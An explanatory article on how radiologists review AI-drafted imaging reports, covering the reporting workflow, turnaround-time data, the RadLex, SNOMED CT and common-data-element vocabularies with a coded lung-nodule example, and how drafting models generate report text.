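# Radiologist Review of AI-Drafted Imaging Reports and the Vocabularies Behind Them

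## What a radiology report is and where an AI draft enters

A radiology report records what a radiologist, a physician who specialises in reading medical images, saw on an examination and how they interpreted it. The doctor who ordered the examination usually acts on the report rather than the images. Radiologists have long written reports themselves or corrected a trainee's draft. Software can now produce an AI draft, which is report text or a set of pre-filled report fields that no radiologist has yet approved. A radiologist then checks, changes and signs it.

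A 2026 column from the American College of Radiology, the main professional body for radiologists in the United States, dates the arrival of AI report-drafting software in clinical work to June 2025, when a team at Northwestern University published its results with a drafting model for chest X-rays. According to the column, more practices have since begun to use drafting models under the oversight of institutional review boards, which vet research on people.

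### One chest radiograph, from order to signature

In a hypothetical case, a 67-year-old woman sees her doctor after a week of cough and fever. The doctor orders a chest radiograph in the electronic health record, the practice's main patient file. The order passes to the radiology information system (RIS), which manages orders, worklists and reports. The RIS gives the examination a number, and every later system uses that number to match images and text to the right patient.

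A technologist opens the order at the scanner, in this case an X-ray unit, and takes a frontal and a side view. The unit sends both images to the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which stores them and includes the viewer radiologists use to read them. The study joins a worklist. When a radiologist opens the study, the images appear in the viewer, and a report form under the same number appears in separate reporting software. The radiologist speaks or types the report there and signs it. The signed text then goes back through the RIS to the health record, where the doctor reads it and the patient often can too.

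An AI draft enters between the PACS and the reporting software. The drafting program receives a copy of the images, and its text can already be in the report form when the radiologist opens the study.

In *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, Chendeb El Rai, Far and colleagues (2026) divide the same route into nine stages, from choosing the examination to following up with the patient, including insurance approval and billing. They found that AI research concentrates on image analysis and reporting, and that few studies cover the earlier stages. Problems at those stages still affect the report. They note that incomplete referrals often force radiologists to piece together the clinical background from scattered notes. If the woman's order gives only "cough", the radiologist can look up the fever in her file, but a program that works from the images alone cannot.

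### The parts of the report

The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, last revised in 2025, suggests a format for reports. The report opens by identifying the facility, the patient, the referring doctor, and the type and date of the examination. Relevant clinical information follows, in this case the cough and fever. The body describes how the staff performed the examination, what the radiologist found, and anything that limited the quality of the study. It also answers the doctor's question and compares the images with earlier ones, if there are any.

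The main parts of a report are the findings and the impression. The findings describe what is on the images. For this patient, they might mention a patchy opacity in the lower right lung, no fluid around the lungs, no pneumothorax (air that has escaped into the space around a lung and can collapse it) and a heart of normal size. The impression states what the findings mean and what to do next. Here, it might give a diagnosis of pneumonia in the right lower lobe and recommend a repeat radiograph in six weeks to confirm that it has cleared. The College wants an impression in every report that is not brief, with a specific diagnosis where possible, a list of alternatives where appropriate, and any further tests that would settle the diagnosis.

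A hurried clinician may read little besides the impression, so a wrong statement there can directly affect treatment. An omission in the findings is harder to notice, because an abnormality not described there will usually be missing from the impression too.

### Dictation, templates and trainees

Before AI drafts, radiologists dictated most reports while looking at the images, and a typist or, in later years, speech-recognition software turned the recording into text. The College's format still has separate entries for the times of dictation, transcription and finalisation, but none for the time when software produced a draft. The College also tells radiologists to proofread the final report. This matters because if the software drops the word "no", "no pneumothorax" becomes "pneumothorax".

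Templates reduced how much radiologists had to dictate. A template for a normal chest radiograph comes with its sentences already in place, and the radiologist replaces the ones that do not fit the patient. The College accepts computer-generated templates as a way of meeting its format. Templates share a hazard with AI drafts, because in both cases the radiologist starts from fluent sentences that nobody has yet checked against the patient's images. An experienced user learns which lines of a template to check because the text is the same every time, but an AI draft differs from one patient to the next.

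In teaching hospitals, a resident, who is a qualified doctor training in radiology, often reads the study and dictates the first version of the report. A senior radiologist then reviews the images, corrects the text and signs it. The College's 2026 column compares proofreading an AI draft to working with a senior resident, "in the best-case scenario". The division of labour is similar, but the comparison fits less well in that a senior radiologist can ask a resident why a sentence is there, and over months learns what that resident tends to miss.

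### Draft, preliminary report, final report

The same words can have very different standing depending on who can read them. An AI draft sits in the reporting software, where only the radiology staff can see it. The radiology department releases a preliminary report to clinicians before the final one, often because an emergency patient cannot wait. A radiologist signs the final report and is responsible for it, and the College calls it the "definitive documentation" of the examination's results.

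The College has rules for preliminary reports because clinicians act on them. The department should label the report as preliminary and keep a permanent copy showing who received it and when, because someone may have based a treatment decision on it. If the final reading differs significantly, the radiologist should tell the treating doctor as soon as possible, in a way that makes receipt reasonably certain, and record that communication in the final report. The Canadian Association of Radiologists' *CAR Standard for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2025) also has a separate section on preliminary reports.

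Once clinicians can see an AI draft, it works as a preliminary report without the protections of one. Suppose an overnight preliminary report on the woman's radiograph describes clear lungs, and the emergency doctor sends her home. In the morning a senior radiologist sees the pneumonia. The preserved report shows what the emergency doctor read, and someone has to call to pass on the discrepancy. Now suppose a badly configured connection puts an AI draft with the same mistake into the health record. The doctor may still send her home, but the text has no label, the department has no record of who read it, and the radiologist who later corrects it has no reason to think anyone needs a call.

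Patients now open nearly half of all radiology reports before the ordering doctor does, according to Imaging Technology News' *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (2026). Text released too early may therefore reach a patient without the training to question it.

A draft that clinicians never see can still be an interpretation rather than a clerical aid. In a passage about technologists, nurses and other non-physician staff, the College holds that a text's content and the thinking behind it make it an interpretation, so even a draft "available only to a radiologist" can count as one. The College bars these staff from writing interpretations but exempts physicians in training. The passage does not mention software, but a draft that names pneumonia contains a reading of the images, and the radiologist who opens it sees that reading even if no one else does.

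### What software drafts, and how radiologists use it

AI drafts come in three kinds. Some programs write only the impression, using findings the radiologist has already dictated. Rad AI's product, mentioned in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), works this way. Other programs detect particular abnormalities on the images and enter the details in a template, such as the size and position of a lung nodule. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and writes text, can produce a full report from the images. SimonMed (2026), a large American chain of outpatient imaging centres, is testing one on chest X-rays.

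These differ in when the radiologist first sees the software's output. With a drafted impression, the radiologist has examined the images and described them before the software writes anything. A drafted full report may be on the screen before the radiologist has looked at the images. The order matters because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence, or to stop looking because the software flags nothing. If the draft for the woman with the cough describes clear lungs, a radiologist who would have spotted the opacity unaided may glance at the images, miss it and sign the report.

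In assistive use, a radiologist reads the study and signs every report. Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) studied this arrangement for chest radiographs in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*. AI sorted the worklist and helped write the reports, a role they describe as "workflow infrastructure rather than as a diagnostic replacement".

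In autonomous use, some reports go out without a radiologist reading the study. For example, a program might judge a chest radiograph normal and send a report to the ordering doctor without anyone in the radiology department opening the images. People in the field use "autonomous" loosely. SimonMed announced that it is "exploring autonomous chest X-ray report generation", but in the same announcement it also mentioned helping radiologists work more efficiently, so "autonomous" may describe only how the text is written. It is useful to ask of any such claim whether a radiologist looks at the images before the report goes out.

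### Why practices want drafts now

Radiology reports are taking longer to arrive. The Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute, a research body with close ties to the American College of Radiology, tracks the time between a scan and its interpretation using claims to Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Its August 2026 release, carried by Imaging Technology News (2026), covers 2.9 million outpatient studies. Turnaround time rose by 177% between 2014 and 2024, and 92% of that increase came from 2022 to 2024. The rise from 2023 to 2024 alone was 27%.

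| Type of imaging | Rise in turnaround, 2014–2024 | Rise in turnaround, 2023–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| CT | 381% | 11.6% |
| MR | 278% | 4.5% |
| Radiography and fluoroscopy | 126% | 35.4% |

Plain X-rays, the main target of full-report drafting so far, had the smallest increase over the decade but a steep increase in the latest year. Christoph Wald, a coauthor, said the reason for the differences is unknown and suggested that practices may have prioritized CT and MR.

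The percentages start from a small base. HealthDay's *2014 to 2023 saw increase in imaging turnaround time* (2026) reports that the mean delay in the institute's earlier study, which ended in 2023, grew from 0.091 to 0.193 days. Radiology Business' *Imaging interpretation turnaround times more than double over a decade* gives the same result as a rise from about 2 hours 11 minutes to 4 hours 37 minutes. The researchers counted calendar days between matched claims rather than timing the hours, so a study that a radiologist read on the day of the scan counts as zero. Each study read on a later day adds at least one full day to the total, so a mean of 0.193 days means that at most about 19 in every 100 studies were read after the day of the scan.

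Eric Christensen, the lead author, told Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that radiologists read most studies on the same calendar day throughout the period, while the share they read a day or more later grew 2.5-fold. The problem is therefore more a growing minority of late reports than a general slowdown. In CBS News' *Why patients are waiting anxiously as medical imaging results take weeks*, a Pittsburgh doctor with Crohn's disease describes waiting five weeks for his own results, during which a flare-up tore a hole in his bowel. The local hospital systems blamed a national shortage of radiologists. This is one account from one city, but an average over millions of studies would hide many like it.

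Not everyone accepts that demand is outrunning supply. A 2026 article in *JAMA Health Forum*, with the Harvard economist David Cutler as first author, argued that declining use of imaging had let the country manage without more radiologists. In *New Commentary Challenges Outdated Claims About Imaging Use and the Radiologist Workforce* (Gonzalez, 2026), the Neiman Institute replies that the article relied heavily on a study of the years 2003 to 2016, and that Medicare data show substantial growth in CT and MRI since then. It adds that radiologists' workload, adjusted for the complexity of examinations, has reached record levels in recent years. The institute is not neutral, since the chair and vice chair of the College's board are coauthors of its latest turnaround study. But Vijay Rao, a coauthor of the older study, also says that those findings should not be used as evidence of falling demand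 today.

The institute projects that the radiologist workforce will be 20.9% larger in 2055, according to a column from the American College of Radiology. This assumes that radiologists keep leaving the profession at the rate seen since the pandemic and that the number of training posts stays the same. The column compares this with projected growth in imaging of between 17% for MRI and 25% for CT. The imaging projections assume that each person continues to have as much imaging as now, according to Applied Radiology's *Studies Shed Light on Future Radiologist Workforce Shortage*. On these figures, the shortage would persist but not get much worse.

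New training posts take years to produce radiologists, so practices are looking for ways to get more reports from the radiologists they have. Earlier AI tools, which flag suspected abnormalities, do not always speed up reporting. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, told Imaging Technology News that they can even slow radiologists down, because someone has to sort the true detections from the false ones. He likened reporting tools to software that drafts a doctor's notes after a clinic visit, which spares the doctor "a blank page".

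## Choosing the vocabulary: RadLex, SNOMED CT and related standards

One radiologist writes "pulmonary nodule", another "lung nodule" and a third "nodule in the right lung". A doctor understands all three, but a program that searches for the exact words "lung nodule" finds only one. A controlled vocabulary is a maintained list of concepts, each with a permanent code, a preferred name and synonyms, so software can treat different wordings as the same thing. *Biomedical Ontologies to Guide AI Development in Radiology* (Filice and Kahn, 2021) gives an example from SNOMED CT, an international clinical terminology. Concept 22298006 has the full name "myocardial infarction (disorder)" and synonyms that include "heart attack" and "MI", so the record stores the same code whichever phrase a doctor picks.

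Many vocabularies also arrange their concepts from general to specific. A search for phakomatosis, a group of inherited disorders of the skin and nervous system, can then return reports that mention only neurofibromatosis or tuberous sclerosis. Filice and Kahn call a vocabulary an ontology when it defines its terms through such relations.

Codes also make reports easier to compare and check. Neuroradiologists mostly describe findings in their own words, which, according to *Determining the applicability of the RSNA radiology lexicon (RadLex)*, makes follow-up examinations by different readers very hard to compare. If the findings carry the code for the right lung and the impression carries the code for the left, a program can catch the mismatch by comparing the two codes. In free text, it would first have to work out which lung each sentence is about.

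### RadLex

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) developed the RadLex vocabulary in 2005. Filice and Kahn explain that it did so partly to supply radiology terms that a general medical vocabulary such as SNOMED CT lacked. Curtis Langlotz, the Stanford radiologist quoted earlier on the value of reporting tools, led the work.

RadLex sorts its terms under 15 top-level headings, and each term sits under a single broader one. "Left lung" (RID1326) belongs under "lung" (RID1301), as *Annotation of figures from the biomedical imaging literature* describes. In Filice and Kahn's 2021 count, 38,165 of some 46,600 terms were anatomical, many of them from an existing ontology of human anatomy. Clinical findings accounted for 2,230 terms and imaging observations for 1,134. RadLex therefore mostly covers anatomy, in great detail, and has far fewer terms for what radiologists see on images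 than its total size suggests.

The current version of RadLex, 4.3, dates from 1 December 2025 and has 46,900 classes, according to BioPortal's *Radiology Lexicon* (2025), an entry in a public library of medical ontologies. RSNA reports "over 75,000 terms", which may include synonyms, but it does not break the figure down. About nine in ten classes (43,060) have no definition, so a radiologist must interpret them from their names and positions in the hierarchy alone.

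RadLex is updated less often than it once was. BioPortal lists eight versions dated 2010. After version 4.1 in November 2020, the next upload came four years later, and version 4.3 came a year after that. The total has grown by fewer than 300 since Filice and Kahn's count. They point out that RadLex depends on volunteers and may not yet include terms new to radiology.

RadLex is free to use, including in commercial products. Under RSNA's *License Agreement and Terms of Use* (2025), a hospital or company may add attributes to terms and create new relations between them, but may not change a term's identifier, name, synonyms or existing relations. A department that finds a misleading synonym therefore has to ask RSNA to correct it. The department can add a SNOMED CT code to a RadLex term as an attribute if it labels the result as an adaptation.

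### SNOMED CT

SNOMED CT covers all of medicine. The College of American Pathologists created it, and a not-for-profit association now known as SNOMED International has owned it since 2007. The international edition contains more than 360,000 concepts, according to SNOMED International's *What is SNOMED CT?*, which makes it nearly eight times the size of RadLex.

SNOMED CT has three main components: concepts, descriptions and relationships. A concept is a single clinical meaning, identified by a number whose digits carry no meaning. Descriptions are the names people read, and each concept has one fully specified name and any number of synonyms, in several languages. Relationships link concepts to each other. Pancreas divisum, a malformation in which two parts of the pancreas fail to join, has an "is a" relationship to congenital malformation of the pancreas and a "finding site" relationship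 to the pancreas. A search for everything that affects the pancreas will therefore include it without anyone having to list it separately. A concept can also have more than one parent. Viral infection of the upper airways comes under both upper respiratory infection and viral respiratory infection, whereas in RadLex it could have only one parent.

SNOMED International publishes a new release of SNOMED CT every month. Its *SNOMED CT July 2026 International Edition* (2026) added about 400 concepts for regions of chromosomes and withdrew 19 from a branch that no longer met its editorial rules. It also updated the map from SNOMED CT to ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, with 84 additions and 54 retirements. Regular editing keeps the content current, but it can also make a code in a department's report template inactive, so someone has to check the templates against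 new releases.

SNOMED CT's licence is more restrictive than RadLex's. Use is free in member countries such as the United States, in low-income countries, and for qualifying research anywhere, according to the US National Library of Medicine's page *SNOMED licensing*. Fees may apply elsewhere. This matters little to a single hospital in a member country, but a company that sells reporting software worldwide has to check the terms in each market.

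No list could hold every disease at every site with every qualifier, so SNOMED CT allows users to combine codes. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Starter Guide* calls a single ready-made code a precoordinated expression and a combination a postcoordinated one. A combination starts with a main concept and a colon, followed by pairs of attributes and values. For example, software can work out that "laparoscopic appendectomy" with the attribute "priority" set to "emergency" means the same as the ready-made code for "laparoscopic emergency appendectomy".

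The rules limit which attributes go with which concepts. A disease may have a finding site (attribute 363698007) and an associated morphology (116676008), the kind of structural change involved. An expression that starts from the structural change and gives it a finding site breaks the rules, even though a human reader would understand it. These restrictions allow software to recognise two expressions as equivalent.

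Side works in a similar way. For a paired organ such as the kidney, the body part takes a further attribute for left or right, and SNOMED International maintains a list of the structures that can take this attribute. Some terms for body parts, such as "upper lobe of the right lung", already include the side.

### Standards for examinations, fields and categories

The LOINC/RSNA Radiology Playbook provides standard names for imaging examinations. One hospital's "CT chest without contrast" may be another's "chest CT non-con", and software must recognise them as the same test to find a patient's earlier scans. RSNA published the first Playbook in 2012 and later combined it with LOINC, a standard for naming laboratory tests and other measurements. RSNA still publishes the rest of RadLex separately. The *Report of the HIMSS-SIIM Enterprise Imaging Community Data Standards Evaluation Workgroup*,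 discussed below, states that all of RadLex merged with LOINC in 2018, but this is true only of the examination names.

Common data elements define the fields of a report. Each is a precise question with a set of permitted answers, and RSNA and the American College of Radiology (ACR) publish them together at RadElement.org. Mehdiratta, Duda and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Integration of AI Results into Radiology Reports Using Common Data Elements*, show why the precision matters. If a program measures the abdominal aorta and returns only a number, the reader cannot tell whether it is in millimetres or centimetres, whether it is the inner or outer diameter, or whether it was measured front to back or at right angles to the vessel. A data element specifies these details in advance. The team drafted a set of elements for their own measurements of the liver and spleen and submitted it to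 the joint programme, which gave each one an identifier. For example, RDE1220 is liver volume in millilitres.

Data elements leave out much of what doctors need to know about the patient. RSNA's *Author Guide and Global CDE Conventions* tells authors to include only features that come from the images, and to omit age, symptoms, earlier diagnoses and anything else already in the patient's record. Under the guide, a set also does not define conditional logic, such as asking about a nodule's margin only if there is a nodule, so the reporting software has to supply it.

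The ACR's reporting systems assign each examination a category linked to a recommended next step. BI-RADS covers breast imaging. The ACR released version 2025 in December 2025, the first new version since 2013, according to Radiology Business' *ACR outlines key changes in the new BI-RADS guidelines*. Lung-RADS covers lung cancer screening with CT. A solid nodule with a mean diameter of 7 mm on a first screening scan falls into category 3, which calls for another low-dose CT in six months.

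A category reduces several observations and a recommendation to one value, which has meaning only within its own system. I-ELCAP, an international lung screening programme, notes that its thresholds differ from those of Lung-RADS and the European protocol. It also cites a comparison in which its protocol needed fewer tests and biopsies for each cancer found, though it has an obvious interest in that result. If a database draws on several programmes, storing the measurements is safer than storing only the categories, because staff can then recalculate a category under different rules.

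### Coding a 7 mm nodule

Suppose the woman with the cough later has a chest CT, and the radiologist sees a 7 mm solid nodule in the right upper lobe. "Solid" means the nodule is dense enough to hide the lung structures behind it. A ground-glass nodule is fainter, so those structures remain visible through it.

The RadLex code for a pulmonary nodule is RID50149, according to Microsoft's *Guidance inference*, part of the documentation for software that extracts information from radiology reports. The nodule's lobe and solid composition each need another term. RadLex has no equivalent of SNOMED CT's grammar for joining terms, so the reporting system has to store the codes side by side and use its own rule to link them. If a report describes two nodules, a list of codes alone would not show which one is solid.

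In SNOMED CT the nodule is 786838002, "Nodule of lung". The code appears in Liverpool Heart and Chest Hospital's *SNOMED codes*, a list that an English specialist hospital provides for general practices. Adding the site gives this expression:

`786838002 |nodule of lung| : 363698007 |finding site| = |upper lobe of right lung|`

The lobe is written here in words, but a stored expression would use its numeric identifier. The nodule code does not include "solid". The hospital advises using this one code for all nodules in general practice, so solid and ground-glass nodules get the same code, although screening protocols treat them differently.

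The data elements come closest to the full sentence. ACR's *Incidental Pulmonary Nodules CT* describes a use for AI software and links it to the RadElement set RDES99. The table compares the three and adds statements a radiologist might need to make about the same nodule.

| Statement | RadLex | SNOMED CT | Data elements (RDES99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung nodule present | RID50149 | 786838002 | Detection: 2, present |
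| In the right upper lobe | Separate anatomical term | Finding site, 363698007 | Location: 1 |
| Solid | Separate descriptor | Not part of the nodule code | Attenuation: 3 |
| 7 mm | Number in a separate field | Number in a separate field | Size: 7, in mm |
| No nodule | Needs a rule in the reporting system | Context "known absent" | Detection: 1, absent |
| Possible nodule | Needs a rule in the reporting system | Context "suspected" | Only 0, unknown |
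| Grown since the last scan | No place for the earlier size | No place for the earlier size | Change: 2, growth |

Negation is the most dangerous of these to get wrong. If a program finds the phrase "no pulmonary nodule" and stores RID50149 alone, the record shows a nodule the patient does not have. SNOMED CT handles this with concepts called situations with explicit context, which specify whether a finding is present, absent or suspected and whom it concerns. The Starter Guide uses them to record a heart attack in a patient's father, so that a search for patients with heart attacks does not return that patient.

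The CT data elements handle absence well but uncertainty badly. Their "unknown" value does not distinguish a radiologist who suspects a nodule from one who could not assess the lung because the patient moved. ACR's *Incidental Pulmonary Nodules Chest Radiograph*, the matching set for plain X-rays, handles uncertainty better because it includes a number between 0 and 1 for how likely it is that an opacity is a true nodule. Its identifiers include RDE565 for size, RDE568 for attenuation and RDE573 for location, but a department should not assume that these carry over to CT.

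The CT set's terms for change over time are unchanged, growth, shrinkage, and increased or decreased attenuation. It defines "unchanged" to the nearest 0.1 mm, which is finer than a pixel on a typical chest CT, so ordinary measurement error could register as growth. "Growth" also doesn't specify how much the nodule grew or over what period. Software can calculate both from two dated measurements, but only if they are linked to the same nodule. The reporting form from NLCSP (2025), Australia's National Lung Cancer Screening Program, provides that link by numbering each nodule and recording the date it was first visible and the image on which it appears.

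Even the size element can cause errors. It records the largest diameter in any plane, whereas Lung-RADS uses the mean of the long and short diameters. A nodule measuring 7 by 4 mm is 7 mm by the first rule and 5.5 mm by the second, which is below the 6 mm threshold for category 3. RSNA's *Example reporting template* records nodule size in centimetres and uses "mixed" for the composition that the data element labels "part solid". A program that moves values between the two has to convert both the units and the terms. Without unit conversion, a 7 mm nodule could be recorded as a 7 cm mass.

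### Radiology detail or links to the patient record

A department that wants coded reports has to decide which vocabulary comes first. RadLex has terms for radiology and is free everywhere, but other departments rarely use it. Many electronic health records use SNOMED CT, so a SNOMED CT code from the radiology report can go straight into the patient's problem list. If the woman's report carries the SNOMED CT code 786838002, her doctor can find her in a search for patients with lung nodules who have not yet had a follow-up scan, whereas the RadLex code RID50149 would first have to be translated.

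The drawback of choosing SNOMED CT is that it may lack codes for findings that mainly interest radiologists. According to the Liverpool list, it has no appropriate code for interstitial lung abnormalities, which are subtle changes on CT in people not known to have lung disease. This is one hospital's judgement rather than the maintainer's, and a later release may have added a code.

A joint working group of two health informatics societies favoured SNOMED CT for labelling body parts in hospital-wide imaging, which also includes dermatology photographs and endoscopy images. In its *Report of the HIMSS-SIIM Enterprise Imaging Community Data Standards Evaluation Workgroup*, SNOMED CT scored 10.28 and ICD-11, the newer edition of the disease classification, scored 4.81. The group set RadLex aside without a score because it serves radiology alone. The result is a weaker guide to what a radiology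 department needs. Representatives of only three of the eleven vocabularies answered the group's questions, and the group assessed terms for anatomy, not findings.

The committee behind DICOM, the standard format for medical images, had already made a similar choice. It took SNOMED as its main source of terms and created its own where it found none, according to the European Society of Radiology's *ESR paper on structured reporting in radiology*. The paper also raises a question of legitimacy, because several organisations maintain overlapping vocabularies and it is not obvious which is best placed to define a given term.

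A good map between RadLex and SNOMED CT would make the choice between them less important, but Filice and Kahn found that links between medical ontologies were sparse. The US National Library of Medicine's Metathesaurus assigns one shared identifier to matching concepts in different vocabularies. In 2021 it included SNOMED CT, LOINC and ICD-10-CM, the American version of ICD-10, but not RadLex.

Several projects have partly linked these vocabularies. The Radiology Gamuts Ontology, which records possible causes of imaging findings, has links to both RadLex and SNOMED CT. Its 55,564 causal relations and its links to other vocabularies make it possible to find, for example, bowel diseases that may affect the urinary system. One is Crohn disease, which can cause a fistula, or abnormal passage, into the bladder. *Development of Medical Imaging Data Standardization for Imaging-Based Observational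 Research* proposed adding RadLex codes to OMOP, a data model for research on patient records that already connects SNOMED CT and LOINC.

Despite these bridges, RadLex has not become a common reference point. *Integrating Heterogeneous Real-World Cancer Data for Semantic Interoperability in Oncology* presents a new ontology for cancer imaging and compares it with seven earlier cancer ontologies. Three of the seven map to SNOMED, and one, for liver cancer, maps to RadLex.

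A vocabulary's coverage depends on whether it has the right concepts and whether it lists the words radiologists use for them. A team led by Taehee Lee of Seoul National University Hospital found that a large language model was better than RadLex at supplying other ways of saying the terms in radiology reports. Yee describes the study, published in the *American Journal of Roentgenology*, in *LLM outperforms RadLex for expanding terms in radiology reports*. The finding weakens the case for RadLex as a list of synonyms, but not the case for permanent codes, because two hospitals can exchange RID50149 and mean the same thing without running the same model.

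SNOMED CT is usually the better first choice for findings that other doctors will act on, because the code has to work outside the radiology department. Data elements suit measurements and fixed descriptors, and RadLex can fill in where SNOMED CT lacks a radiology term. This combination needs more upkeep than a single vocabulary, so a small practice with no one to maintain the maps between vocabularies may do better to code only a few important findings.

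### The case for and against structured reporting

Structured reporting means using fixed sections or fields, often with coded values, instead of free prose. Reports can be structured to different degrees. The ESR paper describes a level at which reports follow a consistent organisation, and they use controlled vocabularies only beyond that level. A department can therefore put every chest CT report in the same order without coding anything, and much of the disagreement is about how much more structure to add.

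The Australian screening form illustrates the argument for completeness. It has separate fields for a nodule's location and type, image quality, and earlier scans. A radiologist dictating freely may forget to mention whether the nodule is solid, and nobody notices until the doctor has to choose a follow-up interval. On the form, an empty field makes the omission visible. The pick lists also make reports consistent, since every radiologist chooses from the same words.

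Coded fields also make reports searchable. Mehdiratta and colleagues report that short codes in the report text at the University of Pennsylvania let staff find every patient with a fatty liver. They also say that data elements make communication clearer and reduce the radiologist's mental load. Their study showed that the values reached the reports, but it did not establish these benefits because it did not compare the reports with free-text ones for clarity or reading time.

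A form can also look complete but be wrong if it contains ready-made sentences, as described earlier for templates. RSNA's example template comes prefilled with a statement that the lymph nodes are not enlarged. A radiologist who forgets to check them may sign a false statement, whereas a dictated report would probably have left a gap that a careful reader could notice. An empty field that the radiologist must fill in avoids this but requires more clicks on every normal scan.

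Rigidity is the other main objection. The location list in the ACR's CT nodule set offers the five lobes, "fissural" (on the boundary between lobes) and "intraluminal" (inside an airway) as alternatives. A nodule in the right upper lobe that touches the fissure fits two of these, and if the software accepts only one, the report loses something the radiologist saw. Free prose can also explain how findings relate, for instance that a nodule is probably a scar because it lies beside an old rib fracture. The Australian form makes some allowance for this by including free-text boxes for benign nodules and signs of infection alongside its pick lists.

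Many radiologists also dislike working through menus, which take their eyes off the images. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention*, a review from July 2026, puts more of the blame on working conditions, saying that people go back to their own wording when the software is awkward, the work is rushed or training is missing. The review recommends a small compulsory core of side, body part and reason for the examination, with codes for each and regular audits. This is advice rather than a tested result, but the core is far smaller than a full set of nodule elements, so a radiologist with a long worklist would have less to fill in.

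Vendors have had little reason to make coding easier. Filice and Kahn observe that few ontologies other than SNOMED CT and LOINC are used in commercial products, and that companies often settle for plain text because coded data takes more work to create and maintain. The radiologist who picks the codes also does much of the work, while researchers, registries and the doctors who see the patient later get most of the benefit. Software that assigns codes to ordinary dictated text could reduce the radiologist's work if its codes are accurate enough that the radiologist does not have to check every one.

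## Producing a draft from the images

Two of the three kinds of drafting software described earlier start from the images. In the findings-first route, a template or a language model turns a list of detected abnormalities into sentences. In the image-to-text route, a vision-language model generates the text directly from the images.

Most research has focused on generating full reports. Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, reviewed 101 studies, some from outside radiology. In 61, the software generated a report from images; in 29, it drafted or structured report text; and in 11, it wrote an impression from findings or a report. The reviewers judged none of the 101 to have a low risk of bias.

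### The findings-first route

Take the 7 mm nodule from the earlier coding example. Findings-first software would handle it roughly like this:

1. A detector gives the scan a score between 0 and 1 for every finding it covers, for instance 0.87 for a lung nodule.
2. The software compares each score with a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the nodule goes on the list. A lower threshold would catch more nodules but add more false ones.
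3. Further programs supply attributes. One outlines the lobes of the lungs and places the nodule in the right upper lobe, and another measures it.
4. A lookup table converts the results into codes or fields. "Lung nodule" becomes its RadLex or SNOMED CT code, and the 7 goes into the data element for size.
5. A template or a language model writes the sentence: "7 mm solid nodule in the right upper lobe."

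One current product, a2z-Drafter, covers 182 findings on CT scans of the head, chest, abdomen and pelvis, with attributes for some of them, according to its maker, a2z Radiology AI. It outputs a list that the hospital's own reporting system can use to prepare the text, so the wording may come from a different company than the detection. HOPPR Presto, by contrast, prepares the text. According to Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026), the practice chooses its own AI models, and Presto puts their findings into each radiologist's existing templates, along with measurements from ultrasound worksheets and bone-density scans.

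Templates are predictable but read stiffly when a patient has several related findings. A language model writes more natural prose. In *Using Large Language Models To Translate Machine Results To Human Results* (2025), an object detector called YOLOv5 marked abnormalities on chest X-rays and GPT-3.5 wrote the reports. The reports scored 0.88 out of 1 for similarity to those written by clinicians, but a report can score high on similarity and still name the wrong side of the body.

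A language model may add details that are not on the list. Developers try to prevent this with rules in the prompt. In *STRIVE* (2026), a system for chest X-rays, the findings in the prose must match the positive findings on the list exactly. The model may borrow only style from earlier reports, and it may use words such as "severe" only for prominent findings. The prompt in *Evidence-Based Text-Conditioned 3D CT Synthesis for Ovarian Cancer* (2026), a project on artificial CT scans, bans "invades" and "metastatic". If a tumour touches another organ, the model may write only that the tumour is "adjacent to" the organ, because contact alone does not prove that the tumour has grown into it. Such rules make additions less likely, but a model can still break them, so the software needs to compare the finished text with the list.

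### The image-to-text route

MAIRA-X, a chest X-ray model from Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, has a typical design. *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts. An image encoder resizes each X-ray to 518 by 518 pixels, divides it into a 37 by 37 grid of 1,369 patches, and turns each patch into a list of numbers describing its appearance. A small network called an adapter converts these numbers into the form the language model uses for words. The language model, which has 13 billion parameters, then takes the converted images and any accompanying text as one sequence and writes the findings section.

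MAIRA-X drafts the report from the current frontal image and, where they exist, the side view, an earlier frontal image, the earlier report and the reason for the examination.

The language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The probability of a whole report is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

`P(y | I, S, H) = P(y₁ | I, S, H) × P(y₂ | I, S, H, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | I, S, H, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)`

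Here y is the report and y₁ to yₙ are its tokens in order. I stands for the current images, S for the prior studies (both images and reports) and H for the clinical history, such as a week of cough and fever. The vertical bar means "given". Each factor is the probability of the next token given all the inputs and the tokens before it. If the model gives "No" a probability of 0.6 as the first word, "pleural" 0.5 after it, and "effusion" 0.9 after both, the phrase "No pleural effusion" has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27.

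These are probabilities of wording, not of disease. The 0.9 means that "effusion" is very likely to follow "No pleural", not that the patient has a 90% chance of being free of fluid.

During training, the model works through reports that radiologists wrote, and the training program adjusts its parameters to make their words more probable. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, use the standard measure of error, which in the notation above is:

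`loss = −(1/n) × [log P(y₁ | I, S, H) + … + log P(yₙ | I, S, H, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]`

With natural logarithms, a word the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. The formula weights every token equally, so "left" or "no" counts no more than "the", although getting "left" or "no" wrong can change a patient's treatment.

The simplest way to write a draft is to take the most probable token at each step, as Kang and colleagues did. If "left" has a probability of 0.51 and "right" 0.49, the draft reads "left", just as it would if the probability of "left" were 0.99.

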